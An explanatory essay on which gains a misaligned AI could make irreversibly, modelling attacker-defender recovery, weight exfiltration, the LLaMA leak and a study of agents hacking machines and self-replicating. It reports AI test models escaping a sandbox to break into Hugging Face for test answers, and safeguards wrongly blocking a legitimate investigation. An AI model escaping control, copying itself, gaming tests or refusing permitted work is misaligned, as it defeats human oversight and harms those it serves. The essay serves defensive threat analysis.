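# Which gains by a misaligned AI would be irreversible

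## What does it mean to say that a gain cannot be undone?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, lists giving false information, concealing its actions and resisting shutdown among the ways such a system might behave. It would not need ill will toward anyone to do these things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual argument under the name of power-seeking. A sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to seek resources, its own continued existence and freedom from interference, because these help it achieve almost any goal.

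A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. Compute means the chips, power and network connections needed to run or train AI models. An AI working against its developers could copy its weights to machines outside their control, learn secrets, take over compute, take money, destroy hardware, kill people or gain political influence. Defenders are the developers, companies, governments and other AI systems that try to stop the misaligned AI and repair the damage.

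Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some whose views appear in the Safety Report find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They were rating the quality of the studies, which cover models only up to mid-2025, not estimating a probability. How long the effects of an attack would last is a separate question from how likely it is, and it matters because defenders need to prepare differently for a loss they can repair the same day than for one that would take more than five years to repair or could never be repaired.

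### Two meanings of "irreversible"

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. A person who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. In this sense, even the theft of a bank card that the owner cancels five minutes later is an irreversible loss, because the five minutes are gone. Since this sense covers every loss, it can't distinguish one loss from another.

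Sunstein was writing about environmental law, where treaties and statutes rely on the word "irreversible" without defining it. He offered two narrower meanings, which *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends to public health and medicine.

One of them is lost flexibility, which economists measure as option value. Sunstein takes his example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. The authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging before they know the costs and benefits. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but if they log it, they have no decision left to make. Preserving it therefore has a value beyond what the forest itself is worth, and the authorities should be willing to pay something for that extra value. Fisher later stated the general conditions for option value: uncertainty about future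 costs and benefits, a prospect of learning more as time passes, and at least one choice that nobody can take back.

In the other sense, a loss is irreversible when nothing else can substitute for what was lost. When people call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible, they mean that no sum of money and no other animal could make up for it, not just that it would be expensive to put right. Sunstein adds that this does not make the tiger infinitely valuable. People trade off unique things against ordinary ones all the time, and they limit what they spend on protecting their friendships and even their children.

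In a conflict, the two meanings can apply to different losses. If the defenders lose their only means of switching off a data centre, they lose a great deal of flexibility, even though a switch is an ordinary object with many substitutes. If an engineer dies whose colleagues can all do the same work, the defenders keep nearly all their options, but the engineer is irreplaceable to everyone who knew them. A death can also be a loss in both senses. Lost flexibility has more effect on who wins, while uniqueness has more effect on how bad the outcome is.

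Three further points in Sunstein's essay apply here. The line between reversible and irreversible is blurred because people can restore many damaged things if they spend enough, so he suggests asking how much the reversal would cost and whether it can happen "on a relevant timescale". An irreversible loss can also be unimportant, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. And precautions cause irreversible losses too. If defenders switch off a data centre to stop an AI, they permanently lose the work its machines would have done while they were off.

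A gain or loss counts as irreversible if it cannot be remedied before the conflict is decided. For example, the loss of a factory that takes three years to rebuild is irreversible for defenders whose conflict with an AI ends after three months, even though the factory could be rebuilt later.

### Return, replacement and devaluation

There are three kinds of remedy. Return takes the asset back, as when a bank reverses a transfer sent to a mistyped account number. Replacement gives whoever lost the asset an equivalent, as when someone drops a phone in a lake and buys another. Devaluation leaves the asset where it is but makes it useless. If a bank cancels a stolen card, the thief still has the card but can't use it.

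Recovery time runs from the loss, not from its discovery, until the remedy is complete. Cancelling a stolen card may take five minutes by phone, but if the thief took it on Friday evening and the owner notices on Monday morning, the recovery time is more than two days, and the thief can use the card until it is cancelled. An AI that hides its actions can lengthen the recovery time in the same way without interfering with the remedy.

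A similar scheme already exists for the everyday mistakes of AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort an agent's actions into five classes:

- no effect;
- restorable, where the earlier state can come back exactly;
- compensable, where a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost;
- hard to recover, where the repair needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort;
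- irreversible.

"Restorable" corresponds closely to "return", and "compensable" to "replacement". Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party restoring it must already have the power to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A mistaken bank transfer fails the second condition because the customer cannot reverse it alone. A leaked document fails the third, even if its owner has backups, because a backup does not undo someone else having read it.

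Their tests also showed that restoring an earlier state can erase legitimate work. When a colleague had changed a different paragraph after an agent's edit, restoring the file to its state before that edit wiped out the colleague's work in all four test files. Defenders who roll a network back to the day before a break-in likewise lose the legitimate work done since, on a larger scale.

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme doesn't properly account for devaluation, though. It puts every intended disclosure to outsiders in the irreversible class, and users of the scheme may not move it to a lower one. This is right about the disclosure itself, because nobody can make a reader forget. But a password is valuable only while it works. If the owner changes it before anyone has used it, the disclosure does almost no harm, even though it can't be undone.

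### What the AI keeps and what the defenders lose

What one side gains is often different from what the other side loses, so one remedy may not reverse both, although people usually talk about undoing a theft as if it would. If a burglar empties a jeweller's safe and the insurer pays the jeweller in full, the jeweller's loss is over but the burglar still has the money. A thief who copies a file gains everything in it, while the owner still has the file. A killing causes a total loss but gives the killer nothing to keep.

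The table applies this distinction to the seven kinds of gain. It leaves out further consequences, such as what the AI might buy with the money.

| Kind of gain | What the AI has afterwards | What the defenders lack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of its weights | A model it can run outside its developers' reach | The power to watch that copy or switch it off (their own copy of the file stays in place) |
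| Secrets | The information | Exclusive knowledge of it |
| Compute | Machines to run on | The use of those machines |
| Money | Funds to spend | The same sum |
| Destroyed hardware | Nothing to hold | The machines and the work they did |
| Human deaths | Nothing to hold | The people, with what they knew and could do |
| Political influence | A say in decisions | Part of their own say in those decisions |

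Of the three remedies, only return reliably undoes both the AI's gain and the defenders' loss, because reversing a transfer takes the money from the AI and gives it back to the defenders. Replacement repairs the loss but leaves the gain intact. Devaluation reduces the value of the gain. It also helps with the loss when what was lost was exclusive possession, as with a password, but it does not bring back a machine or money. Defenders can therefore fully repair a loss while the AI still benefits from the matching gain.

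Insurance makes this easy to miss. The insurer is one of the defenders, as the jeweller is, so when it pays the jeweller, the loss only moves from one defender to another. The defenders as a group are still as poor as they were on the morning after the burglary. A new server is different, because somebody has built a machine that did not exist before.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) runs into the same difficulty in banking. Banks hold capital in reserve against losses, and the paper argues that nothing comparable exists for harm by AI agents, partly because some of that harm is irreversible. A reserve can offset a loss of money, but it cannot undo a destructive action on infrastructure. The contrast is useful, but it treats a loss as "reversible" if the bank's accounts can be restored, even though whoever took the money still has it.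 The claim about infrastructure is perhaps a little too strong, since a reserve can pay for new machines, though it cannot make up for the time lost before they arrive.

Humans can lose a great deal even when an AI gains nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI acquiring it, because disruption alone can be enough. If power and communications fail across a country, its government may be unable to direct anything, but that does not mean anyone else can.

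### Recovery in the study of loss of control

Most published work on the subject is about control as a whole. The Safety Report defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still has. The change matters because the new wording describes how hard recovery would be, rather than whether people at the time can see a way to achieve it. It also clearly includes cases where defenders regain control but suffer terrible losses. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme of emergency response on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery.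 According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers consider, among other factors, whether damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

Judging only whether defenders can regain control leaves out other permanent harms. Defenders might regain full control by shutting down every running copy of an AI, but the people it killed would still be dead.

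Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a finer division, into three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of the term. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They derived the three degrees by placing these 12 on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds.

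- Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance.
- Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one of them an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and people eventually pull the machines offline and recover slowly.
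- Strict loss of control is damage of the greatest severity that nobody can ever stop. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

Persistence is about how hard something is to stop, not whether its effects can be undone. Stix and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean stopping a row of dominoes partway, not standing the fallen ones up again. In one of their examples of deviation, a coding AI deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Stopping the AI was simple, but recovering the data depended on whether somebody had a backup, which a measure of persistence doesn't capture. A harm can also be very hard to stop but repairable afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about the largest disasters, that severe disruption is not yet permanent loss if people survive and have, or can recover,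 enough capacity and freedom of action.

The graph behind the three degrees has another weakness, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge in part. They used estimated economic damage as a stand-in for both axes, on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 at one dollar to 100 at $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores about 62 on this scale. There was no separate figure for persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both axes and all 12 points lie on one diagonal line. Using two axes is a good idea, but the data do not yet test whether severe harms are also the persistent ones.

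*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts more than 66 types of harm into eleven categories and orders them from least to most reversible. Environmental harm comes first, because extinct species do not return and ecosystems may need centuries to recover. Damage to physical infrastructure is second, and physical or medical harm, which includes death, is third. Social, cultural and political harm is sixth, digital harm is seventh, and financial harm is last.

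Broken bridges rank above death because each category lumps together very different things. Medical harm includes minor injuries that heal as well as deaths, and Khan and Prithula note that harm from infrastructure failure can also be irreversible when people die. A single list also needs a common scale, and the banking paper doubts that one exists, because there is no defensible way to convert a leaked record into a sum of money or a broken rule.

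The bigger problem with applying the ranking to a conflict is that it covers only harm to victims. Financial harm comes last because restitution, insurance, re-employment or welfare can make up for most of it, but only restitution could take anything away from the thief. Digital harm ranks low partly because backups and patches can repair a damaged system, but neither would delete a copy of the weights that an AI had already sent elsewhere.

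A gain's permanence does not determine how useful it is. The extinction of a frog species would be near the top of a ranking by permanence, but it would give an AI no advantage. Stolen money would be at the bottom, yet an AI could spend it on compute to run more copies of itself. That makes it a compounding gain, one that its holder can use to make further gains. The corresponding danger for defenders is a disabling loss, which removes their means of responding or repairing. Even a one-day outage can be a disabling loss if it happens on the day they need to act.

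## How does the chance of recovery change a contest between a fast attacker and a slower defender?

A conflict with a misaligned AI would probably be a long series of losses and remedies, rather than a single loss and remedy like a stolen bank card. The AI breaks into a server, the defenders clean it, and the AI breaks in again. The AI might also act much faster than the defenders. How much that speed helps depends on whether the defenders can recover what they lose, and two small mathematical models make the difference easy to calculate.

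### One resource that changes hands

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, described a game about secret break-ins. Three of the four worked at RSA Laboratories, part of a security company that had itself suffered a targeted attack in 2011.

In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Each has a button, and pressing it takes some effort but puts that player in control until the other presses. Neither can see the other's presses, so a player can find out who was in control only by pressing. A press represents a break-in by the attacker or a reset by the defender, such as reinstalling the server's software. Both want to control the resource for as much of the time as possible without putting too much effort into presses.

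In the simplest version, both players act at regular intervals, each starting at a random time so that neither can predict the other. Suppose the defender resets a server ten times a day, or every 2.4 hours, and the attacker breaks in once a day. The break-in falls at a random point between two resets, so the attacker controls the server for half of that gap on average, which is 1.2 hours, or 5% of the day.

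The same reasoning works for any speeds. Say the attacker moves A times a day and the defender moves D times a day, where D is larger. The chance that a break-in falls in any particular gap between resets is A/D. There is never more than one break-in per gap, and it gives the attacker half the gap on average:

attacker's share = (A/D) × ½ = A/(2D)

If the attacker is faster, the roles swap:

defender's share = D/(2A)

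An AI that breaks into a server ten times a day, while the defender resets it once a day, holds the server 95% of the time. If both act equally often, each holds it half the time. Who held the server at the start doesn't affect these shares, because that advantage lasts only until the other player's first move.

### When a player should give up

Suppose the resources an attacker spends on a break-in are worth as much to it as three hours of controlling the server. If the defender resets the server more often than once every six hours, a break-in yields less than three hours of control on average, so the attacker loses more than it gains and should stop trying. van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make resets easy enough to repeat often. They suggest, for example, running servers as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can rebuild from a clean copy with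 much less work than physical ones.

In the same game, if each player keeps adjusting its speed to the other's, the two speeds settle at a point where the player whose moves cost more gets no net benefit. If a break-in costs one and a half times as much as a reset, for example, the attacker still holds the server a third of the time, but its break-ins cost as much as it gains. A defender can do better by fixing a fast rate in advance and letting the attacker learn it. Driving the attacker out is then worthwhile even if a reset costs up to about 1.9 times as much as a break-in.

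The chance of recovery is less reassuring against an AI, because automated break-ins could be very cheap, especially if the AI runs on stolen machines and pays nothing for electricity. The cheaper a break-in is, the more often the defender has to reset to make it unprofitable.

Regular resets also have the weakness that an attacker can predict them. Someone who has stolen a password can check whether the owner has changed it by trying to log in, while the owner has no equally simple way to detect the theft. An attacker who knows when the last reset happened can break in immediately after the next one and hold the resource nearly all the time. To drive out such an attacker in the example above, the defender would have to reset more often than every three hours, rather than every six.

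The alternative is to reset at random intervals, so that the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. This removes the informed attacker's advantage, but a break-in is more likely to fall in a long gap between resets than a short one. With ten resets a day on average, an attacker who breaks in once a day would therefore hold the server for about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

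### Several resources

*BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the basic game to include disloyal insiders, explains that a player in the basic game holds either the whole resource or none of it. Real networks have many parts. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources and covers both an attacker who needs all of them and one who needs only one.

If an attacker and a defender compete for five servers, and both act on each server equally often and at random times, the attacker controls each server half the time. If it takes the servers independently and needs all five at once, it succeeds 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. If it needs only one, it succeeds about 97% of the time.

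The best timing depends on whether the attacker needs all five servers or only one. An attacker who needs all five should seize them together, which raises its share from 3% to 17%. The defender should then reset them at separate times, because a single clean server is enough to stop the attacker. When the attacker needs only one, the defender must keep all five clean and should reset them together, which lowers the attacker's share from 97% to 83%. An AI looking for any machine to keep running on needs only one, so its defenders would face the harder version of the game.

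### Many assets and a head start

The other model tracks a stock of assets, such as 100 servers. The AI seizes servers held by the defenders at a rate of 10% per day, and the defenders recover servers held by the AI at a rate of 40% per day. These numbers are illustrative.

At first the AI gains about ten servers a day and loses none. As it gains more, it has fewer left to seize and the defenders have more to recover. When it holds 20 of the 100 servers, it seizes 10% of the other 80 each day and the defenders recover 40% of its 20. Both come to eight servers, so its total stays at 20.

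In symbols, let x be the share the AI holds, a the rate of seizure and r the rate of recovery:

change in x per day = a(1 − x) − rx

The change is zero when x = a/(a + r), which here is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. In *Threshold FlipThem*, Leslie, Sherfield and Smart found the same average share in a version of FlipIt where both players choose at random which of several resources to take.

A head start disappears quickly. After t days, the difference between starting with some servers and starting with none has shrunk to e^(−(a+r)t) of its original size. With these rates, half of it is gone after about 33 hours and over 99% after ten days. If the AI opens with a surprise attack that takes 60 servers, ten days later it holds, on average, less than half a server more than it would have without the attack. If both sides worked twice as fast, the AI would still end up with 20 servers, but the head start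 would fade in half the time.

If the defenders can't recover anything (r = 0), the AI holds 95% of the servers after thirty days. An AI working at half the speed would also reach 95%, but after sixty days. A slower AI therefore takes longer to get the same share, rather than ending up with a smaller one as it does when the defenders can recover servers.

| Recovery rate per day | Share the AI holds after 30 days, starting from none | Share at which it settles |
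|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 91% |
| 0 | 95% | 100% |

The middle row describes defenders who need 100 days on average to recover a server. In a conflict that lasts a month, they do hardly better than defenders who cannot recover any.

The value of moving first is clearest if the AI can succeed only once. Suppose it seizes 30 servers in a surprise attack and the defenders then block every further attempt. The defenders recover nearly all 30 within ten days if the recovery rate is 0.4, but the AI keeps all of them permanently if the rate is zero.

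### Recovery usually starts with detection

Most recovery begins only when somebody notices a problem, unlike resetting everything on a schedule, which defenders can do without knowing whether anyone has broken in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm. In 2025 intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For cyber espionage the median was 122 days.

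We can roughly estimate the effect of these delays by keeping the AI's rate of seizure at 0.1, treating the medians as averages and assuming that the repair itself takes no time. A 14-day delay makes the recovery rate about 0.07, and the AI's share settles at 58%. With a 122-day delay, it settles at 92%. The real delays may well be longer, since the medians can't include intrusions that nobody has found.

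Detecting an intrusion helps the defender only if the repair works. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers install on network equipment. It often survives reboots and standard cleaning, and has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the program, they may have no record of how the attackers got in or what else they reached. If half of all cleaning attempts fail, the recovery rate in the server example drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the AI's share rises from 20% to 33%.

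Later versions of FlipIt include some of this. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) adds separate times for protection, detection and reaction. *PoolFlip* (2025), a simulated environment for training AI attackers and defenders, adds a "check" move that reveals who holds a resource without changing the holder. A defender might check by scanning a machine or reading its logs, and an attacker might quietly test whether its access still works.

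Defenders also have less time to act on early warnings than they used to. Criminal groups often specialise, so one breaks into a network and another does the serious damage. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that saw a minor alert in 2022 might have had a working day to deal with it before the hand-over.

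### Too many losses at once

A constant recovery rate implies that defenders who lose ten times as many servers also recover ten times as many, but a real team can recover only so many a day. Suppose the limit in the example is nine. This normally makes no difference, because holding the AI to 20 servers takes only eight recoveries a day. But if the AI starts by seizing 80 servers at once, the defenders need about seventeen days to bring its holding below 23, compared with about six without the limit. If the limit is six a day, the AI's holding settles at 40 and the defenders never get it back to 20.

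So a large first strike can be worth much more than the simple model implies, even when every single server is recoverable.

The best evidence of such a limit comes from the patching of software flaws, though it is indirect, because a patch closes a way in but doesn't recover a machine already taken. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. The records cover flaws that attackers are known to use, and count each affected machine as a separate case. Over four years the number of cases grew 7.7 times, to 527 million. The median time to fix a case stayed at nine days and organisations fixed more cases than ever, yet the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million.

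Abbasi concludes that patching has reached the limit of what people can do when they must review and approve each step, and that only automation can raise that limit. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the growing backlog is hard to dismiss. Verizon's other figures also got worse. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. That median is much longer than nine days, presumably because a flaw counts as completely patched only when the last affected machine is patched.

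The data also predate the recent surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws. Verizon, quoted in SecurityWeek, warns that AI could create a "capacity crisis" for security teams by quickly turning known flaws into attacks. Defenders can also use AI, and if it speeds up their repairs enough, the limit would matter less.

An attacker can also attack the defender's means of repair. Kutscher found that ransomware groups, which lock their victims' data and demand payment, increasingly destroy backups and attack the systems that manage virtual machines. In the stock model, this lowers the recovery rate for every asset, including those the attacker hasn't touched yet.

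More worryingly, *Analysis of an SEIR Epidemic Model with Saturated Incidence* finds that a disease can persist when treatment capacity is too low, even if each case would infect fewer than one other person on average while the disease is rare. A small outbreak dies out, but one large enough to overwhelm treatment can sustain itself. Seized servers would behave more like infections if the AI used them to seize others, which would make them a compounding gain.

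### Harm that takes only a few minutes

FlipIt scores players by how long they hold the resource. Van Dijk and colleagues say it suits attackers who want lasting control, as opposed to a "one-time mission". As motivation, they cite the theft of information from RSA and the use of Stuxnet, the malicious program that disabled an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. These are awkward examples, because retaking a network doesn't make stolen information secret again or repair broken machines.

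In the earlier example, the attacker holds a server only 5% of the time, because the defender resets it every 144 minutes and the attacker breaks in once a day at a random moment. Suppose the attacker needs 30 uninterrupted minutes to copy a file. A break-in gives it enough time unless it falls in the last 30 minutes before a reset, so each attempt has a 114/144, or 79%, chance of success. After three days, the chance that the attacker has copied the file is about 99%, even though the defender controls the server 95% of the time and is winning easily by FlipIt's measure.

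To prevent this, the defender has to reset more often than every 30 minutes, because the outcome depends on the AI's longest single hold rather than its total share of the time. A faster AI would need a shorter hold, so the defender would have to reset even more often.

Physical systems raise a similar problem. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) notes that earlier work on FlipIt mostly treated the contested resource as static. In *FlipDyn* (2022), the players instead compete for control of a system that keeps changing, and their costs depend on its current state. If an attacker overheats a furnace for ten minutes, it will still be overheated, and may be cracked, when the operators regain control.

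## Can an escaped copy of a model's weights be recalled?

The owner of a copied set of weights still has the original, so defenders need the other copy destroyed, not returned. They can't confirm that it has been. Someone who hands over a stolen hard drive may have a second one, and a search of every computer the defenders know about can't rule out a copy on one they don't know about.

Defenders would have to delete every copy, because anyone with one copy can make more. Suppose an AI has put its weights on 100 machines, and the defenders have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the rest. The chance that they delete all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

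### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, somebody posted a torrent link to them on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can also pass it on, so there is no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

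Meta asked websites to remove the files, and Hugging Face, where people share AI models, complied. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, an agent acting for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub took action against the whole network of 403 repositories, made up of the original and users' copies of it. But the program only fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing it did not remove the weights themselves.

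The LLaMA weights later reappeared on Hugging Face too. Hugging Face's *llama-7b* page, which offered the smallest version, recorded 193,615 downloads in one month. A note on the page asked people to use the files only if Meta had granted them access. In a June 2023 letter, US senator Hawley (2023) complained that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

Meta didn't try as hard to recall LLaMA as a government would to recall a dangerous AI. It told Vice that it stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers, and in July 2023 it released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for many commercial uses. But the people passing LLaMA around weren't hiding it, whereas a misaligned AI would have good reason to hide its copies. I expect defenders would therefore find the copies harder to track down than Meta did, even with much greater effort.

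Two incidents in 2026 came close to weight theft. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes exposed datasets and login details, but no copied weights. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* covers the other incident, in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training another model on such exchanges, a method called distillation, reproduces some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. Banning the accounts afterwards doesn't remove what the other model has learned.

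### Copies that make more copies

People spread LLaMA's weights, but in May 2026 Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested whether AI models could spread weights by themselves, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They put an AI agent on one machine, connected it to another that had a planted security flaw, and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of a model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered test queries.

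Some of the agents ran on open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download these models' weights, and each Qwen agent copied its own. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are closed models, available only through their developers' services. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead.

| Agent | Weights installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
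|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

The headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a big difference for GPT-5.4. That is appropriate for an AI that wants to copy itself, since it wouldn't refuse. The figures also rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored only 6% on the same test.

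The copies could repeat the process. In one trial, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different planted flaw at each step. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, although the last copy was working and could have continued. Min (2026) concludes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough. Defenders would also need several countries to cooperate. Palisade, quoted in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, calls this a jurisdictional nightmare.

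In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, again leaving out refusals. A copy can try many times, and at 6% per attempt it needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one new copy. A replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy with enough machines to attack could make 17 attempts in less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder, and Kutscher's figure for 2025 was 14 days. Either delay would be far too long to stop the number of copies from growing.

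Palisade also built a simulator that combines the measured success rates and times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, one copy of Claude Opus grew to 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that pace, deleting 99.9% of the copies would set the AI back by only about nine hours.

The researchers call this an upper limit, and real conditions would be much harder. Each target had one easy flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have. The targets also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents didn't have to look for victims because their instructions named the machine to attack. Every target had chips powerful enough to run the model, but few servers reachable from the internet do. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main bottleneck.

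The experiment also left out what may be the hardest step for a closed model, getting the weights out of the developer's data centre, because Qwen's weights were already public. In some runs the agent, most often Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though the researchers hadn't suggested that it could. The experiment didn't measure whether a model would try to spread without being told to, since the researchers instructed it to. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

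Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that he doubted a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could copy itself this way, because it needs too many resources. Other experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B alone take up about 119 gigabytes. This objection is fair for an ordinary office network but weaker for networks with suitable chips, because, as Air and colleagues point out, people who work with AI models routinely move files of this size.

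### A copy needs machines to run on

If defenders can't delete every copy, they can still try to make the remaining ones less useful. In the terms used earlier, this is devaluation rather than return.

Weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them, and running the largest models takes a lot of equipment. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with 64 or more AI chips for running it, though another set-up uses eight of the newest chips. Mozilla describes such a model as open, but says most people who have it can't run it. Smaller models are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on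 one chip scored 23 points below.

An escaped model of this size therefore needs a small data centre to run, and without one it can only be stored on a disk. Defenders can stop it from acting by shutting down its machines, but this doesn't delete the model, which can run again whenever it gets access to other machines.

This protection weakens with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year. An AI willing to switch to a newer, smaller model could therefore get the same abilities from a gaming computer, although the stolen file itself would stay the same size.

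### How quickly a stolen model ages

A copied model keeps the abilities it had on the day of the theft, but its advantage over everyone else shrinks as developers release better models. An AI that can break into a hospital's network in December can still do so in June, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

If someone steals the best closed model on the day of its release, the gap between closed and open-weight models is roughly the time until anyone can download one that is just as good. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Several other leading open-weight models since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

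Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may well be more reliable, since developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen. For hacking, probably the most relevant skill for an AI trying to spread, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

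A stolen frontier model would probably stay ahead of the models anyone can download for three to ten months. It isn't clear whether this lead is shrinking. The AI Security Institute's estimate was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since fallen, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The period could be longer if an AI escapes months before its planned release, because those months would add to its lead. Raschka compares public release dates, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The period could also be longer if defenders stop training new models out of caution, because the stolen model would then take longer to become outdated.

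The developer is among the best-equipped defenders because it still has the original model. It can match the escaped copy on the first day, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up, and it may soon have a better model. Anthropic's best public model went from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 to 5.2 within about six months. The developer can also study the original for weaknesses that the escaped copy shares, at least until the copy changes.

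Using the original model is risky, however, if it has the same misaligned aims as the copy. Even a trustworthy model may not help. After the OpenAI models' break-in, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable in its investigation, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company turned to open-weight models instead.

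An outdated model can still do harm. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model used in Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, was more than six months behind the best closed models. It still built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received, for about $1,000 each.

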